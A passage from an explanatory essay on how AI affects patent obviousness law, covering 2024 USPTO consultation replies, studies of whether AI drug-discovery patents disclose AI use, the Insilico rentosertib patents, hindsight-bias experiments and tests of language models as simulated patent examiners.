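The office also asked about enablement, secondary considerations, and whether Congress should amend the Patent Act. It took written replies until July 29. It also scheduled a public listening session for July 25, according to the USPTO's *Impact of the proliferation of AI on prior art and PHOSITA* (2024).

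### Who replied

One of the letters is number 66 in the office's public file, which suggests several dozen replies. They came from trade groups, drug companies, lawyers, engineers, universities and academics. In the Law360 news report *AI Prior Art Is Either Nothing New Or A Red Flag*, Kass (2024) described technology companies, drugmakers and industry organizations as "torn". The UK's Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys (CIPA) also sent observations, but said in its notice about them, *USPTO*, that they were not its formal position.

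Responding to the consultations was voluntary, and most of the organizations that did so have money or professional interests at stake. Their letters show which arguments each side is willing to make, and are most informative when a group concedes something that hurts its members or agrees with its usual opponents. Measuring what share of patent lawyers or chemists holds a given view would take a survey with a known sample and response rate.

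None of the large groups whose letters appear below asked Congress to change the Patent Act. The American Intellectual Property Law Association, a bar group, came closest. In its summary, AIPLA (2024) asked for more guidance, examples and examiner training, and suggested amending the law only if it becomes unworkable. The groups may agree partly because the present standard is so vague that each side can hope examiners will read it the way that side prefers.

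### The same comparison, opposite conclusions

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) makes the clearest case for counting AI. CCIA argued that AI had already raised the level of ordinary skill in some fields, as computer-aided design had done earlier. An eighteenth-century engineer was no less intelligent than a modern one, but worked with pen, paper and slide rule. CCIA wanted the office to state that the skilled person has access to AI tools, but accepted that the effect would vary by field. This position was milder than the rule it had supported a year earlier.

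CCIA's view suits its members, because large technology companies often face lawsuits over patents on small features of complicated products, and a higher bar would make those patents easier to defeat. Baker Botts' *Patent Obviousness in the AI Era*, a law firm's review of the replies, reports that the High Tech Inventors Alliance, another group of technology companies, took a similar view. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for strong patent rights, also noted that AI may let inventors draw on prior art from more fields, which would raise the level of skill. The council had little to gain from conceding this, so its concession is better evidence than CCIA's letter that the point is sound.

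Commenters on the other side also compared AI to computers and calculators. Baker Botts reports that several of them saw no reason to change the skilled-person standard because AI is another tool that improves what people can already do. The comparison better supports CCIA's position. Patent law needed no special rule for computers, but computers made routine some engineering work that once took months. AI can likewise raise the level of ordinary skill even if it is an ordinary tool.

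The Innovation Alliance argued instead that the skilled person already has all the relevant prior art and so gains nothing from AI. This is close to Villasenor's view of AI as a search aid, and it has the same limit, because a model that designs a new molecule does more than find existing documents.

### What patent owners asked for

The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024) are more cautious. The association's board included people from Amgen, Pfizer, Merck and Novartis as well as Google, Apple and Amazon, so its letter probably had to satisfy companies that disagree about patents, and it reads like a compromise. The association accepted that AI "might enhance" the skilled person's abilities, but also said that the growing availability of AI "should not change the obviousness analysis".

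In practice, it would let examiners consider an AI model only if

1. the model was available to the skilled person before the filing date,
2. nobody had trained it on information from after that date, and
3. any information it used to produce a particular answer was also from before that date.

These conditions make sense if an examiner runs a model to see whether it produces the chemist's molecule. But developers often keep their training data secret, so an examiner or a rival company might be unable to prove that a model qualifies, even if every chemist in the field was using it. Papers published before the filing date that describe chemists using the model would be simpler evidence, because nobody would have to run it again.

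The association was more relaxed about enablement. It said examiners could consider whether an AI tool reduces the experiments needed to make and use an invention, which would help patent owners defend broad claims. An examiner who followed both parts of the letter might readily assume that chemists have AI tools when deciding whether an application explains enough, but demand much more proof before assuming the same for obviousness, a combination that worries Ni.

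CCIA represents technology companies, and its answer on enablement also fits their interests. It said AI could already write code to fill gaps in a software patent, but that in drug discovery AI might produce "a wide array of unviable outputs" for people to sort through. On that view, AI does more to support broad claims in software than in drugs. The distinction had a technical basis in 2024, since a programmer can test code in seconds while a chemist has to make a molecule before testing it.

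### The fear of a superhuman standard

AUTM, an association for people who license university inventions, has more than 3,000 members, and its professionals filed over 160,000 patents for academic inventors between 2013 and 2022. AUTM (2024) raised a different concern in its letter. It warned the office not to create a "superhuman PHOSITA" (PHOSITA is the US abbreviation for the skilled person), because breakthroughs might then look obvious. It wanted a high threshold before AI changes what counts as obvious, since people can absorb only so much information.

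AUTM also described its own inventors as "early adopters of new tools, including AI Tools". That isn't quite a contradiction, because early adopters are by definition ahead of the ordinary worker. But AUTM added that if a tool is findable and accessible, a skilled person "would be expected to know about it". Taken literally, that standard could make a new model part of ordinary skill sooner than the patent owners' test, which depends on whether people in the field use the model frequently.

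AUTM's most useful suggestion was that a model might support a reasonable expectation of success once researchers have shown that it predicts results at least as well as the best accepted method that doesn't use AI. If a model predicted binding as reliably as a laboratory test, the chemist would have good reason to expect its top suggestion to work. In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, Rai also wants the law to emphasize reliability, partly because patents on speculative AI output could discourage more careful research.

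CCIA approached the same problem by comparing an AI system to a die. Nobody can predict the next roll, but it will always be a number from one to six. Similarly, a model's suggestions might be unpredictable even though nearly all of them would work, and CCIA thought only the chance of success should matter. That argument helps the chemist's rivals more against a claim to every binder than against a claim to a single molecule.

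### How to find out which tools are ordinary

Most of these disagreements depend on which tools ordinary researchers use, a factual question that the replies suggest several ways to answer. CCIA would build on existing programs that send examiners to visit companies and bring in outside experts to train examiners. AUTM suggested a public index of AI tools. Liza Vertinsky, a law professor at the University of Maryland who said she had no clients or industry funding, wanted evidence of actual practice. In *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA*, Vertinsky (2024) argued that the skilled person should reflect how people in the relevant field use AI to acquire, create and apply knowledge.

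These approaches could lead to different results for the chemist. Suppose someone posted a free drug-design model two months before she filed, but only a few chemists had tried it. Suppose also that every large drug company had a private model of about the same quality.

| Approach | New free model with few users | Similar private models at every large company |
|---|---|---|
| AUTM: could a skilled person find and use it? | Probably counts | Probably doesn't count |
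| Intellectual Property Owners Association: was it accessible and in frequent use? | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| CCIA: how does the industry use AI? | Probably doesn't count yet | Might count |
| Vertinsky: what do people in the field actually do? | Probably doesn't count | Might count |

Vertinsky's approach fits the word "ordinary" best, but it is hard to apply to private models. Examiners might learn about these models on a company visit, but an applicant can't easily challenge an examiner's memory of the visit, and the February 2024 guidance requires reasons based on facts. Dated publications, testimony and sales records would be fairer evidence.

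Counting private models could also hurt people who don't have them. Vertinsky warned that access to the most sophisticated AI may be unequal and highly concentrated, and wanted the office to consider the effects on competition and on who can get patents. If examiners judged a university chemist by the standards of a large company's private model, she might lose a patent on work that was difficult for her and for most of her colleagues. If examiners ignored such models, the company could patent work that was routine for it, which is the problem Ni raised. A fair answer would depend on how many researchers in the field have access to such models.

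Only AUTM pointed out that, even if an old model is ordinary, a skilled person might be expected to retrain it on new public data. If a laboratory published thousands of new measurements for the chemist's protein in January and she filed in March, the retrained model might find molecules that the original would not. AUTM thought this expectation should depend on common practice in the field, which seems right.

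### Distant fields and machine-written prior art

AI also makes it easier to search other fields. CCIA argued that this should make more prior art from those fields relevant, but it still wanted examiners to explain why AI would connect a given field to the inventor's. For example, a model for designing semiconductors might well include information about metals, but probably not about making paint. The Intellectual Property Owners Association replied, in effect, that being able to find something quickly doesn't give anyone a reason to look for it. AUTM saw no need for examiners to consider a broader range of prior art, and noted that American examiners already consider a broader range than European ones.

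The two main groups disagree less on this point than they seem to, since both would require a reason to look at the distant document. They would disagree about a chemist whose usual model searches physics and materials science by default, because she wouldn't need a special reason to look in those fields. Evidence about how the model normally works could settle such a case.

AI can also write prior art in enormous quantities. Several letters mention All Prior Art, a website that publishes automatically generated descriptions of possible inventions. A company could post a list of a hundred million model-generated molecules that includes the chemist's. If the list counts as prior art, her molecule may no longer be new, even if nobody has ever looked at that entry.

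A document counts as a printed publication only if interested people with ordinary skill could find it with reasonable diligence. CCIA thought AI authorship shouldn't matter, but it agreed with the patent owners that huge, poorly indexed collections may fail this test. AUTM went further and wanted a human to be responsible for every document. It would also disqualify "Malicious Disclosures", such as millions of molecules with no known use, published to block other people's patents. That would protect universities, but examiners would have to judge a publisher's motives, which is harder than judging accessibility and enablement from the document itself.

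IEEE-USA (2024), which represents American engineers, distinguished stored documents from chatbot replies. It argued that if an examiner prompts a model after the filing date, the answer isn't prior art because it didn't exist until then. It thought such prompting might still be relevant to whether a combination was obvious to try. Bulk lists could matter in the same way by giving researchers options to test, but a list of a hundred million molecules gives a chemist almost no guidance unless it ranks them.

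### How the 2024 letters have aged

Some of the replies rest on mid-2024 assumptions about AI. IEEE-USA called the leading language models of the time "untrustworthy" and wanted examiners to use them cautiously, if at all. Language models have become far more capable since then, so that judgment needs new evidence. IEEE-USA also said that engineers' decades of using predictive and simulation software had changed how much experimentation counts as undue, and this point has held up better.

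AUTM thought that computer models might change what counts as obvious in "five years, fifty years, or one hundred and fifty years", and considered it unhelpful to guess when. In drug research, the shorter end of that range now looks more realistic. Venable's *AI and Enablement After Amgen v. Sanofi* (October 2025) described AI as "rapidly becoming a standard tool" in the life sciences for predicting drug candidates and planning how to make them. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* (2026) reported that AI was being used more often to invent drugs.

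These are lawyers' descriptions of an industry they advise, and neither gives a count of users. They support the claim that many drug researchers use AI, but they don't show that an ordinary medicinal chemist had a particular kind of model on a particular date, which an examiner would need to know.

Ni describes "self-driving laboratories", where robots run experiments and feed the results back to an AI system. These could eventually allow people without specialist training to do the work. Ni also reports that some practitioners expect drugs invented autonomously by AI to appear by 2030, citing a 2022 talk by Corey Salsberg of Novartis. Salsberg was on the board of the Intellectual Property Owners Association when it told the office that AI shouldn't change the obviousness analysis. A drug company can hold both views, but the second will be much harder to defend if AI starts inventing drugs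 by itself.

CCIA's caution about drug discovery is still partly justified. Ni notes that poor data remains a major problem and that researchers have trouble consistently verifying the therapeutic effects claimed for AI-generated molecules. A tool can therefore be common without being reliable enough to make its suggestions obvious, so an examiner would need evidence of both its common use and its reliability.

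The office's later work on AI has concentrated on inventorship. The April 2024 request built on efforts under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025, Baker Botts said only that future guidance "may" address ordinary skill. The November 2025 guidance confirmed that the usual test of conception applies whether or not an inventor used AI (Kim, 2026, *When AI drives discovery*). In the spring of 2026, Ni still considered the skilled person's access to AI highly uncertain.

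The inventorship guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, which hints at how they might be treated in judging obviousness. Examiners already assume that the skilled person has the ordinary equipment of the field. If they applied the comparison to obviousness, that equipment would include a drug-design model as soon as ordinary chemists used it. Owners who welcomed the guidance on inventorship would then find it harder to show that their inventions are not obvious.

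## What patent records show about AI use

If examiners are going to assume the skilled person has a drug-design model once ordinary chemists use one, they need a way to tell when that happened. Patents are dated and cover every field of technology, but inventors rarely explain in them how they found what they claim, and companies that use AI to find drugs almost never mention it there.

### Four patents out of 135

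Rai, a law professor at Duke University, counted how often such companies mention AI. To identify AI-assisted drugs, her team started with companies instead of searching patents for words like "machine learning", because that search would miss every patent that left AI out.

1. In August 2023, they took 508 companies that PitchBook, a database of venture-backed firms, listed under AI drug discovery or a closely related heading.
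2. They kept the companies that had at least three patents and whose marketing suggested that they relied on AI alone to find treatments. That left 28.
3. They added 12 more "AI-native" companies from a 2022 review, all with drugs in clinical trials, for a total of 40.
4. They collected the companies' US patents and set aside those on AI systems and other software. The rest covered molecules, formulations and new ways of using drugs.

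The last step matters because a company that patents a drug-design model has to discuss AI. Rai cites a count by Mateo Aboy and colleagues, who found that about two thirds of 421 patents on medical AI software included some information about the model's architecture and training. But a patent on a model doesn't identify the molecules the model produced.

As of December 2023, the 40 companies held 135 patents on drugs and other results, and only 4 mentioned using AI. The molecule patents generally described a protein that needed blocking and then a family of molecules that might block it, without explaining the steps in between.

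Rai admits that some of these companies may have exaggerated their use of AI to attract investors. But even if half of the 135 inventions involved no AI, and all 4 mentions were in the other half, about 94% of the AI-assisted patents would still not mention AI use.

For comparison, Rai read 50 drug-molecule patents chosen at random from a dataset she had built for earlier research. Their inventors also wrote little about discovery, which was common in drug patents long before AI. They usually mentioned only the known molecules they had altered to make the new one, but Rai still considers this more than the AI-native companies disclosed. She gives no counts for the 50 patents, and part of the difference may be technical, since a generative model may not start from any particular molecule that the inventors could mention.

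### Less testing in animals

Rai and Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, then studied the evidence that these companies put in their patents, publishing "What patents on AI-derived drugs reveal" in *Science* in 2025. According to *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), a critical post on the patent law blog IPKat, they examined 77 patents on drug compounds from a list of more than 100 AI drug companies. They matched each with a randomly chosen patent from a non-AI company. Both patents in a pair came from the same law firm, from companies in the same USPTO size category, and from within two years of each other.

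| What the patent reports | AI drug companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any experiment in live animals | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds tested in animals | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Tests of how the body handles the drug, including toxicity | 12% | 26% |
| A specific formulation | 1% | 14% |

Freilich and Rai counted what the patents report, and a company can test a drug without putting the results in its patent. Duke Law School's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025) therefore overstates the first row by describing it as the share of firms that tested on animals before getting their patents.

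Freilich and Rai worry that AI companies are claiming molecules too early, which could discourage others from developing them. IPKat replies that patent law doesn't require animal data, that more than half of the matched patents had none either, and that young companies have always filed early to attract investors. The matching only partly addresses this last point, because the USPTO's small-company category includes firms with up to 500 employees, so a twenty-person startup could be paired with a much more established business. Freilich and Rai accept that their data doesn't prove AI companies file earlier.

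For judging obviousness, it would be more useful to know how unusual the molecules are. The abstract for a later Freilich and Rai project, *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs*, describes extracting molecular structures from patents and measuring their novelty. They preliminarily find that the average AI-generated drug is no more novel than the controls. If that holds up, it is evidence against the idea that models routinely lead chemists to molecules they wouldn't otherwise have considered. The drugs could still be nonobvious, since a molecule can closely resemble a known one and still behave unexpectedly. In *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* (March 2026), Freilich and Rai saw evidence of scientific progress in these patents, along with new legal challenges.

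### The drug that AI designed and the patent that doesn't mention it

Insilico Medicine, one of the best-known AI drug companies, is an unusually clear example of the gap between patents and practice. Its drug rentosertib, earlier called INS018_055, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, by blocking TNIK, a signaling protein involved in scarring. In 2026, as the drug was about to enter the last phase of clinical trials, the law firm Steptoe quoted a company press release saying that the drug's "chemical structure was designed with generative AI".

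Several Insilico patents cover the drug, and commentators have looked at different ones. IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025) examines US patent 11,530,197, in which claim 5 covers compound 112, which appears to be rentosertib. In that patent, Insilico explains how to make the compound and reports tests on enzymes, liver material, cells, and animals with scarred lungs and skin, but doesn't explain how anyone came up with the structure. The European Patent Office's *Analogs for the Treatment of Disease* (2024), the record for the European application in this group, gives the earliest filing date as February 2021.

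Rai and Steptoe discuss an older group of patents. Patent 11,795,160, which Rai dates to a first filing in 2019, claims a family of compounds that includes rentosertib. Patent 11,739,078 claims ways of using a similar family to block a kinase, the type of protein TNIK is. Rai says Insilico apparently hadn't tested in animals before the 2019 filing, which fits IPKat's account of animal tests in the later patent. *Methods of Inhibiting Kinases*, a February 2020 application on the same subject, names Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zavoronkovs as its inventors. Le Fil IA's *Quand une IA conçoit un médicament, à qui revient le mérite ?* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the patent on the drug's structure names five people, including the chief executive.

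In 2024, Insilico's scientists described the rest of the work in *Nature Biotechnology*. As Steptoe recounts it, they used an AI platform called PandaOmics to search for new drug targets for scarring, and TNIK ranked first among the kinases. A second platform, Chemistry42, then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules. People picked the pocket on TNIK where a drug should attach, set the platform to propose structures that would bind there, and added a further requirement to narrow the results. The first molecules they made bound TNIK strongly but had other flaws, and a further round of optimization led to rentosertib. It took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate.

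### What a challenger could do with the difference

Insilico's paper gives a rival a detailed account to use in court, which most challengers would have to extract from a company's private files.

Steptoe outlines how a rival might attack the inventorship of Insilico's patents. The rival would use Insilico's own account to argue that AI, not the people named on the patents, conceived at least rentosertib itself. If a court agreed, the patent might be impossible to correct, as Goldstein and Holman warned. Steptoe takes no position on whether the patents have this defect.

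The attack looks stronger against claim 5 of the 2021 patent than against the older patents. Claim 5 covers one compound, and the published account suggests that nobody had its structure in mind until the models had run. People had already chosen where and how a molecule should bind, but those choices are closer to a research plan than to a structure. The older patents claim families of compounds. To attack those claims, a rival would need to know who had thought of each family by 2019, and an account of how the models later arrived at rentosertib may not show that.

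Insilico has been preparing its defense. In *Navigating the USPTO’s AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery*, its general counsel, Wang (2025), writes that the models produced a diverse set of candidates and that choosing among them took "significant human expertise". She also describes the detailed logs the company keeps to show what each named inventor contributed. The point about expertise is probably Insilico's best argument, because it also helps on obviousness. If picking rentosertib from the candidates took unusual judgment, then people did something inventive, and an ordinary chemist with the same models might have picked something else.

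But a rival could quote other parts of Wang's article. In arguing that the people who build generative AI systems for drug discovery deserve more credit, she writes that these systems "actively contribute novel intellectual content". She also says that making a compound is often "a standard follow-up step". She is concerned there that contract chemists might become inventors by accident, but her remark makes it harder for Insilico to cite synthesis as part of its own scientists' inventive work.

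A rival could also try to prove obviousness with an argument like the one in *Kubin*. Other researchers had already published the structure of TNIK and some molecules that block it, which would support part of that argument. The rival wouldn't need to show that anyone wanted to treat lung scarring, because another good reason to block TNIK could be enough for a claim to the compound itself. It would be harder to show that ordinary chemists had models comparable to Chemistry42 by February 2021, and that those models would have led them to rentosertib. Insilico's paper is good evidence of its own capabilities but much weaker evidence of other companies', so the rival would want those companies' records from the same period.

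### Why applicants leave AI out

The simplest explanation for a patent that doesn't mention AI use is that applicants don't have to disclose it. Instructions for making a drug can satisfy the enablement requirement regardless of how the inventors found the drug.

Rai thinks applicants also keep quiet because they are afraid that an account of AI use could help someone argue that no human invented the drug or that the drug was obvious. Duke Law School quotes her comparing the system to "Don't ask, don't tell". On the first risk, Le Fil IA reports that Sarah Korman, head of legal affairs at Alphabet's drug company Isomorphic Labs, said that without a human inventor there is no invention and no patent.

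Companies have made the argument about obviousness openly. When the USPTO asked about disclosing AI use, five companies including Atomwise and Relay Therapeutics pointed to the sentence in § 103 that protects inventions however they were made, and said that examiners who read about the discovery process might fall into hindsight bias and reject good applications. Former USPTO directors Andrei Iancu and David Kappos argued in 2024 that describing every prompt would waste everyone's time and might call human inventorship into question. IPKat adds a risk unrelated to obviousness or inventorship, that a company describing its methods might reveal it had infringed someone else's patent on an AI tool.

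These statements make the fear credible, but they don't show how much of the nondisclosure it explains. The conventional patents Rai read disclosed nearly as little, and their owners had no AI use to hide. Lawyers probably also drafted the applications for many of the 135 patents before the Federal Circuit decided *Thaler* in August 2022. If fear were the main cause, mentions of AI should have become rarer as the DABUS cases drew attention. A count by filing year could test that, but it would need many more patents, since this set contains only four mentions. Insilico's behavior also fits habit better than fear, since it published its methods in a leading journal while its patents were in force.

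Omitting AI's role from a patent application also has drawbacks. IPKat suggests that Insilico might have gained from including the discovery story, particularly in Europe, where the reasoning behind an invention matters more. Evidence that AI found an unexpected benefit could support a patent, and might even justify a broader one, especially if competitors had no similar model.

### Counting from outside

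Patents don't reveal who used AI, so researchers have to look elsewhere. Druedahl and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Development*, searched a commercial database of 102,454 approved and experimental drugs for AI-related terms. According to Rai, they found 165 cases, or about 0.16%. Most involved finding or designing molecules, but the only approved drug among them involved a statistical method for estimating whether a trial would succeed. The 0.16% figure doesn't measure the share of drug projects that use AI, because the database covers many drugs that predate current models and the search could find only entries that mentioned AI.

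Researchers in China have also inferred AI use from which company owns a patent. *Structural characteristics and evolutionary trajectories of knowledge recombination* began with 92 Chinese AI drug companies from an industry report and ended with 494 patents granted to 58 of them between 2011 and 2024. The set is larger than Rai's, but a patent's presence in it shows only that an AI company owns it. AI is much easier to spot when it is part of the product. In *Innovation and policy challenges of AI–drug hybrids*, Panagopoulos, Sideri and Cohen (2026) describe patent applications that tie AI so closely to a drug that the drug could be unusable without it. As with the heart monitor in *AliveCor*, the presence of AI in the product doesn't show whether anyone used AI to design it.

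Sorting patents by company can understate AI's effect, because companies in the comparison group use AI too. IPKat points out that many large drug companies work with AI firms or build their own tools, and Freilich and Rai acknowledge that they couldn't measure this. Suppose that AI was involved in 90% of AI companies' patents and 40% of the comparison group's. If using AI made an obviousness rejection 10 percentage points more likely, the rejection rate would rise by 9 points in the first group and 4 in the second. A researcher would see a gap of only 5 points, half the true effect, and the gap would shrink toward zero as AI spread through the comparison group.

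Nobody appears to have published a count of obviousness rejections for AI-assisted inventions, in drugs or any other field. Freilich and Rai planned to study how examiners review the patents in their dataset, which would be a start. Such a study could also look at the correspondence between applicants and examiners. Rai notes that if an examiner asked about AI, the answer would appear in that correspondence and not in the patent.

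The records are also old by the time anyone can read them. The USPTO normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so most applications first filed since the middle of 2025 were still secret in early December 2026. The patents Rai examined stop at the end of 2023, and IPKat notes that those in the *Science* study date from before the rise of large language models. Even if every applicant disclosed AI use, the published applications would show an examiner how chemists worked at least a year and a half earlier.

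An examiner trying to set the level of ordinary skill can easily misread patents' silence about AI. A chemist who writes that she used a standard model risks having a court quote the statement against her, as in *Kubin*, and leaves dated evidence that later examiners could use against other applicants. If she says nothing, the next examiner has one less reason to think such models are ordinary. An examiner who relied on patents alone would conclude that hardly any drug chemists used AI, though press releases might suggest that all of them did.

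## Experiments on AI as a stand-in for the skilled person

Patents rarely record how their inventors used AI, so they can't show what an ordinary chemist with a model would have found. A researcher might find out by giving a model the prior art and the problem, but not the invention, and seeing what it produces. Examiners, judges and jurors have to imagine a similar test when they decide whether an invention was obvious, and experiments suggest that people do this badly.

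### What one extra sentence does to a juror

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first experiment on hindsight bias in patent law. Mandel gave mock jurors about a page on a technical field, its prior art and a problem an inventor was trying to solve. One group judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a skilled person. Another group read the same page plus one sentence that revealed the invention. The inventions, a baseball marked with finger positions for different pitches and a fishing lure with salt mixed into the plastic, came from real lawsuits.

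*A Nonobvious Comparison* (Mandel, 2016) pools the baseball results with those of an identical study from *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007). With the extra sentence, the share of participants who called the baseball obvious rose from 34% to 71%, and the share for the lure rose from 23% to 54%. Mandel also tried warning jurors about hindsight bias, giving them the *Graham* framework, and requiring a specific teaching, suggestion or motivation, but none of these significantly reduced the effect.

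Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, doubt that the gap between Mandel's two groups is a bias. The groups answered slightly different questions, since the first had to say whether *a* solution was obvious and the second whether *this* solution was. Both groups also had far less information than a real jury, so people who were shown the solution may reasonably have used it to make sense of the rest. And nobody can call the gap a bias without knowing which group was closer to what a skilled person would have thought, which Mandel did not show.

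Lunney and Johnson then surveyed students about a cheap toothbrush meant to match floss between the teeth and an ultrasonic brush behind them. Among students who had not seen a solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who had. A third group saw four possible designs and learned that only one had been developed, but not which one. Just 38% called that design obvious. A fourth group wrote down their own ideas before seeing the same four designs, and 58% of them called it obvious.

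Lunney and Johnson think that working on the problem made the fourth group reason more like skilled people, and that seeing the answer has the same effect on people who lack the skill. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The 58% is about halfway between 48% and 70%, and a group of fifty is too small to show which one it matches. The answers also varied widely. The share who found the last of the four designs obvious rose from 6% to 48% after people wrote down their own ideas.

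Neither study tested working engineers. A more general obstacle is that people are poor at judging what is obvious to somebody else. Mandel describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognize half of them, but the listeners recognized 3%. Technical training may not help much. When Mandel compared obviousness decisions at the patent office and in the courts, the data didn't support the idea that technically sophisticated decision-makers are better at taking the skilled person's view. A model could therefore be far from perfect and still be useful, but it would need more than extra knowledge, because knowing too much is part of why people misjudge what is obvious to others.

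### Can probability measure obviousness?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. In *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models*, Lee (2022) asked whether those probabilities could measure obviousness. If a model trained on past patents approximates the skilled person, then high-probability text may be obvious and low-probability text nonobvious. Lee left this as an open question for legal scholars and didn't test it.

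Lee tested autocomplete by training seven models, called PatentGPT-J, on US patents up to 2020 and measuring how many keystrokes they would save someone typing out 500 claims from early 2022. The best model saved 56.8% of keystrokes, slightly more than a model thirteen times its size.

That doesn't mean the model could have come up with half of each invention, because Lee's test gave it the correct preceding text before it predicted each word, including any part of the invention already described there. Claims also contain many stock phrases that a model can predict regardless of the technology.

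Wording can also distort a test based on word probabilities. In one of Lee's examples, the next word in the claim was "duct", which the model rated most likely, at 22%, but in that run it generated its fifth choice, "conduit". An engineer would see little difference between the two words, but the test would rate "conduit" as more surprising. A patent lawyer could therefore make an ordinary invention seem inventive by choosing unusual words.

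Length also lowers the probability a model gives a text. If a model gives each of 100 words a 90% chance, the chance of getting all of them is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, even though no single word is surprising. Averaging across the words corrects for length but hides the inventive part. If 99 of the words have a 90% chance and the one that matters has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the geometric mean only falls from 90% to about 82%. Nonsense can also have a low probability, so a nonsensical claim would score as highly inventive.

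Counting ideas would make more sense, because it is much closer to the obviousness test in § 103. A researcher could give a model the same problem and prior art a hundred times, then ask chemists how many of the answers contained the claimed feature in any wording.

### Models as patent examiners

Newer experiments have models decide real cases. In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) gave 14 simulated examiners 100 US patent appeals from 2009 to 2024, 90 of which involved obviousness. The examiners all ran on the same language model, Qwen3-235B, and followed the same steps, but differed in settings such as strictness, seniority and how readily they combined documents.

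The settings had a large effect on decisions. The most lenient type of examiner granted the patent or asked for an amendment in 99.5% of cases, compared with 7% for the strictest type. Strict examiners were expected to favor applicants less often, because Jang and colleagues had instructed them to resolve doubts against the applicant. Raising strictness alone cut favorable decisions from about 42% to 8%. In a separate run on 50 of the cases, adding a passage about supervisors and quality audits cut favorable decisions by 13 to 21 percentage points for the four moderate types. Examiners disagreed most at the obviousness step.

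Jang and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on accuracy, though they weren't trying to predict outcomes. Where the appeal board had upheld a rejection, an average of 61% of the simulated examiners also rejected the application. Where the board had reversed one, 43% sided with the applicant. Agreement was about 53%, barely better than chance, when weighted by the number of cases and with split decisions left out. But the sample was deliberately full of difficult cases, and a mixture of strict and lenient examiners would not agree consistently with anyone.

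The explanations don't show which examiner was right. In one case, a lenient examiner, like the appeal board, found that the prior art didn't teach the invention, while a strict one, like the original human examiner, called the invention an obvious extension. Jang and colleagues had two other models grade all 1,400 explanations for legal coherence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70%. If a model can write a coherent argument for either result, the quality of its argument is poor evidence that the result is correct.

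Accuracy scores can mislead too. *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) tested models on novelty, a simpler question than obviousness, where random guessing scores about 50%. A model given only the claim, without the prior art, scored highest, at 75%. It couldn't have compared the invention with anything, so it must have relied on wording that correlated with the result. It scored zero on an adversarial set of cases. The best language model given the prior art scored 71% overall and 68% on the adversarial set, which makes its lower overall score more believable.

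In *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025), classification models failed to capture how claims corresponded to the cited prior art. Chikkamath (2026) argues in *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* that better scores on patent searching often reflect how researchers built the test. *PatRe* (2026) had models write both examiners' rejections and applicants' replies. The models were better at writing the replies, and they often reduced complex technical distinctions to superficial similarities, even when they had the right documents.

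These weaknesses matter because obviousness depends heavily on that comparison between claim and prior art. They may not last, since the main model in *The Patent Lottery* dates from 2025 and newer models may do much better. But a more capable model trained on more recent text will also have more hindsight.

### How a model acquires hindsight

The problem is easiest to see with dates attached to the chemist's molecule.

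1. In March 2024, she files a patent application. Nobody else has thought of the molecule.
2. In September 2025, the patent office publishes her application. Other chemists test the molecule, write papers about it and add it to databases.
3. In 2026, a developer trains a new model on text that includes those papers.
4. In 2027, a rival gives the model only prior art from before March 2024 and asks for a molecule that blocks her protein. The model produces hers.

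The rival will argue that any chemist with AI could have found it, but the model may only be repeating what it learned from the papers. Instructing it to ignore everything after March 2024 probably won't help, because warnings didn't work on Mandel's jurors and nobody can easily check whether a model has complied. Removing her patent from the training data isn't enough either, because later papers might reveal that her protein has a useful pocket, or that a certain type of molecule works well, without mentioning her.

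*The Patent Lottery* is open to this objection. Its cases end in 2024 and its main model came out in 2025, so the training data could have included the patents and even the appeal decisions, though the model's results show little sign of this. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses a single point in time, although something that wasn't obvious to a software engineer in the 1990s might be obvious to one in 2020.

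Lee's experiment came closer to a fair test because the models' training data stopped in 2020 and the test claims came from patents granted in 2022. But obviousness depends on what was known before the filing date, and applicants often wait a year or two for a patent, so some of the training data may have appeared after the inventors filed.

A fair test needs a model without internet access whose training data, including fine-tuning data, end before the filing date. The documents in the prompt need the same cutoff and should include many unhelpful ones, because supplying only the relevant papers gives away much of the solution. The person who writes the question shouldn't have seen the invention.

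Lord Justice Arnold, a British judge, has proposed a similar procedure for human experts. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* explains that lawyers would first ask an expert what people in the field commonly knew, then show her the prior art and ask what steps it made obvious, and only then show her the patent. The expert may already have heard of the invention, but a model with an early enough training cutoff can't have been trained on it, and both sides can run the model as often as they like.

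A cutoff date limits what a model could have learned, but not how capable it is. In 2027, a developer could train a powerful new model using only text from before March 2024. That model would have no hindsight about the chemist's molecule, but it might design drugs far better than any tool she or her colleagues had when she filed. If it produced her molecule, that wouldn't show that the molecule was obvious at the time. A model built in early 2024 would be a better stand-in for the skilled person, if a copy still existed.

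The patent office could avoid some of these difficulties by testing models on applications it hasn't published yet. Unless the applicant had already described the invention elsewhere, no model could have learned the answer. The office would need to run the models on its own computers to keep the applications secret, and the results would apply only to recent inventions. Still, the office could find out how often current models come up with what people are trying to patent.

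### What general AI tools can produce

Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025), in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, tested whether AI could write a plausible patent specification, the part of a patent that explains how to make and use an invention. They tried two specialized patent-drafting tools, Edge and Vaero, along with ChatGPT-4o, on four fluid dynamics technologies. Two already existed and were well documented, and two were hypothetical.

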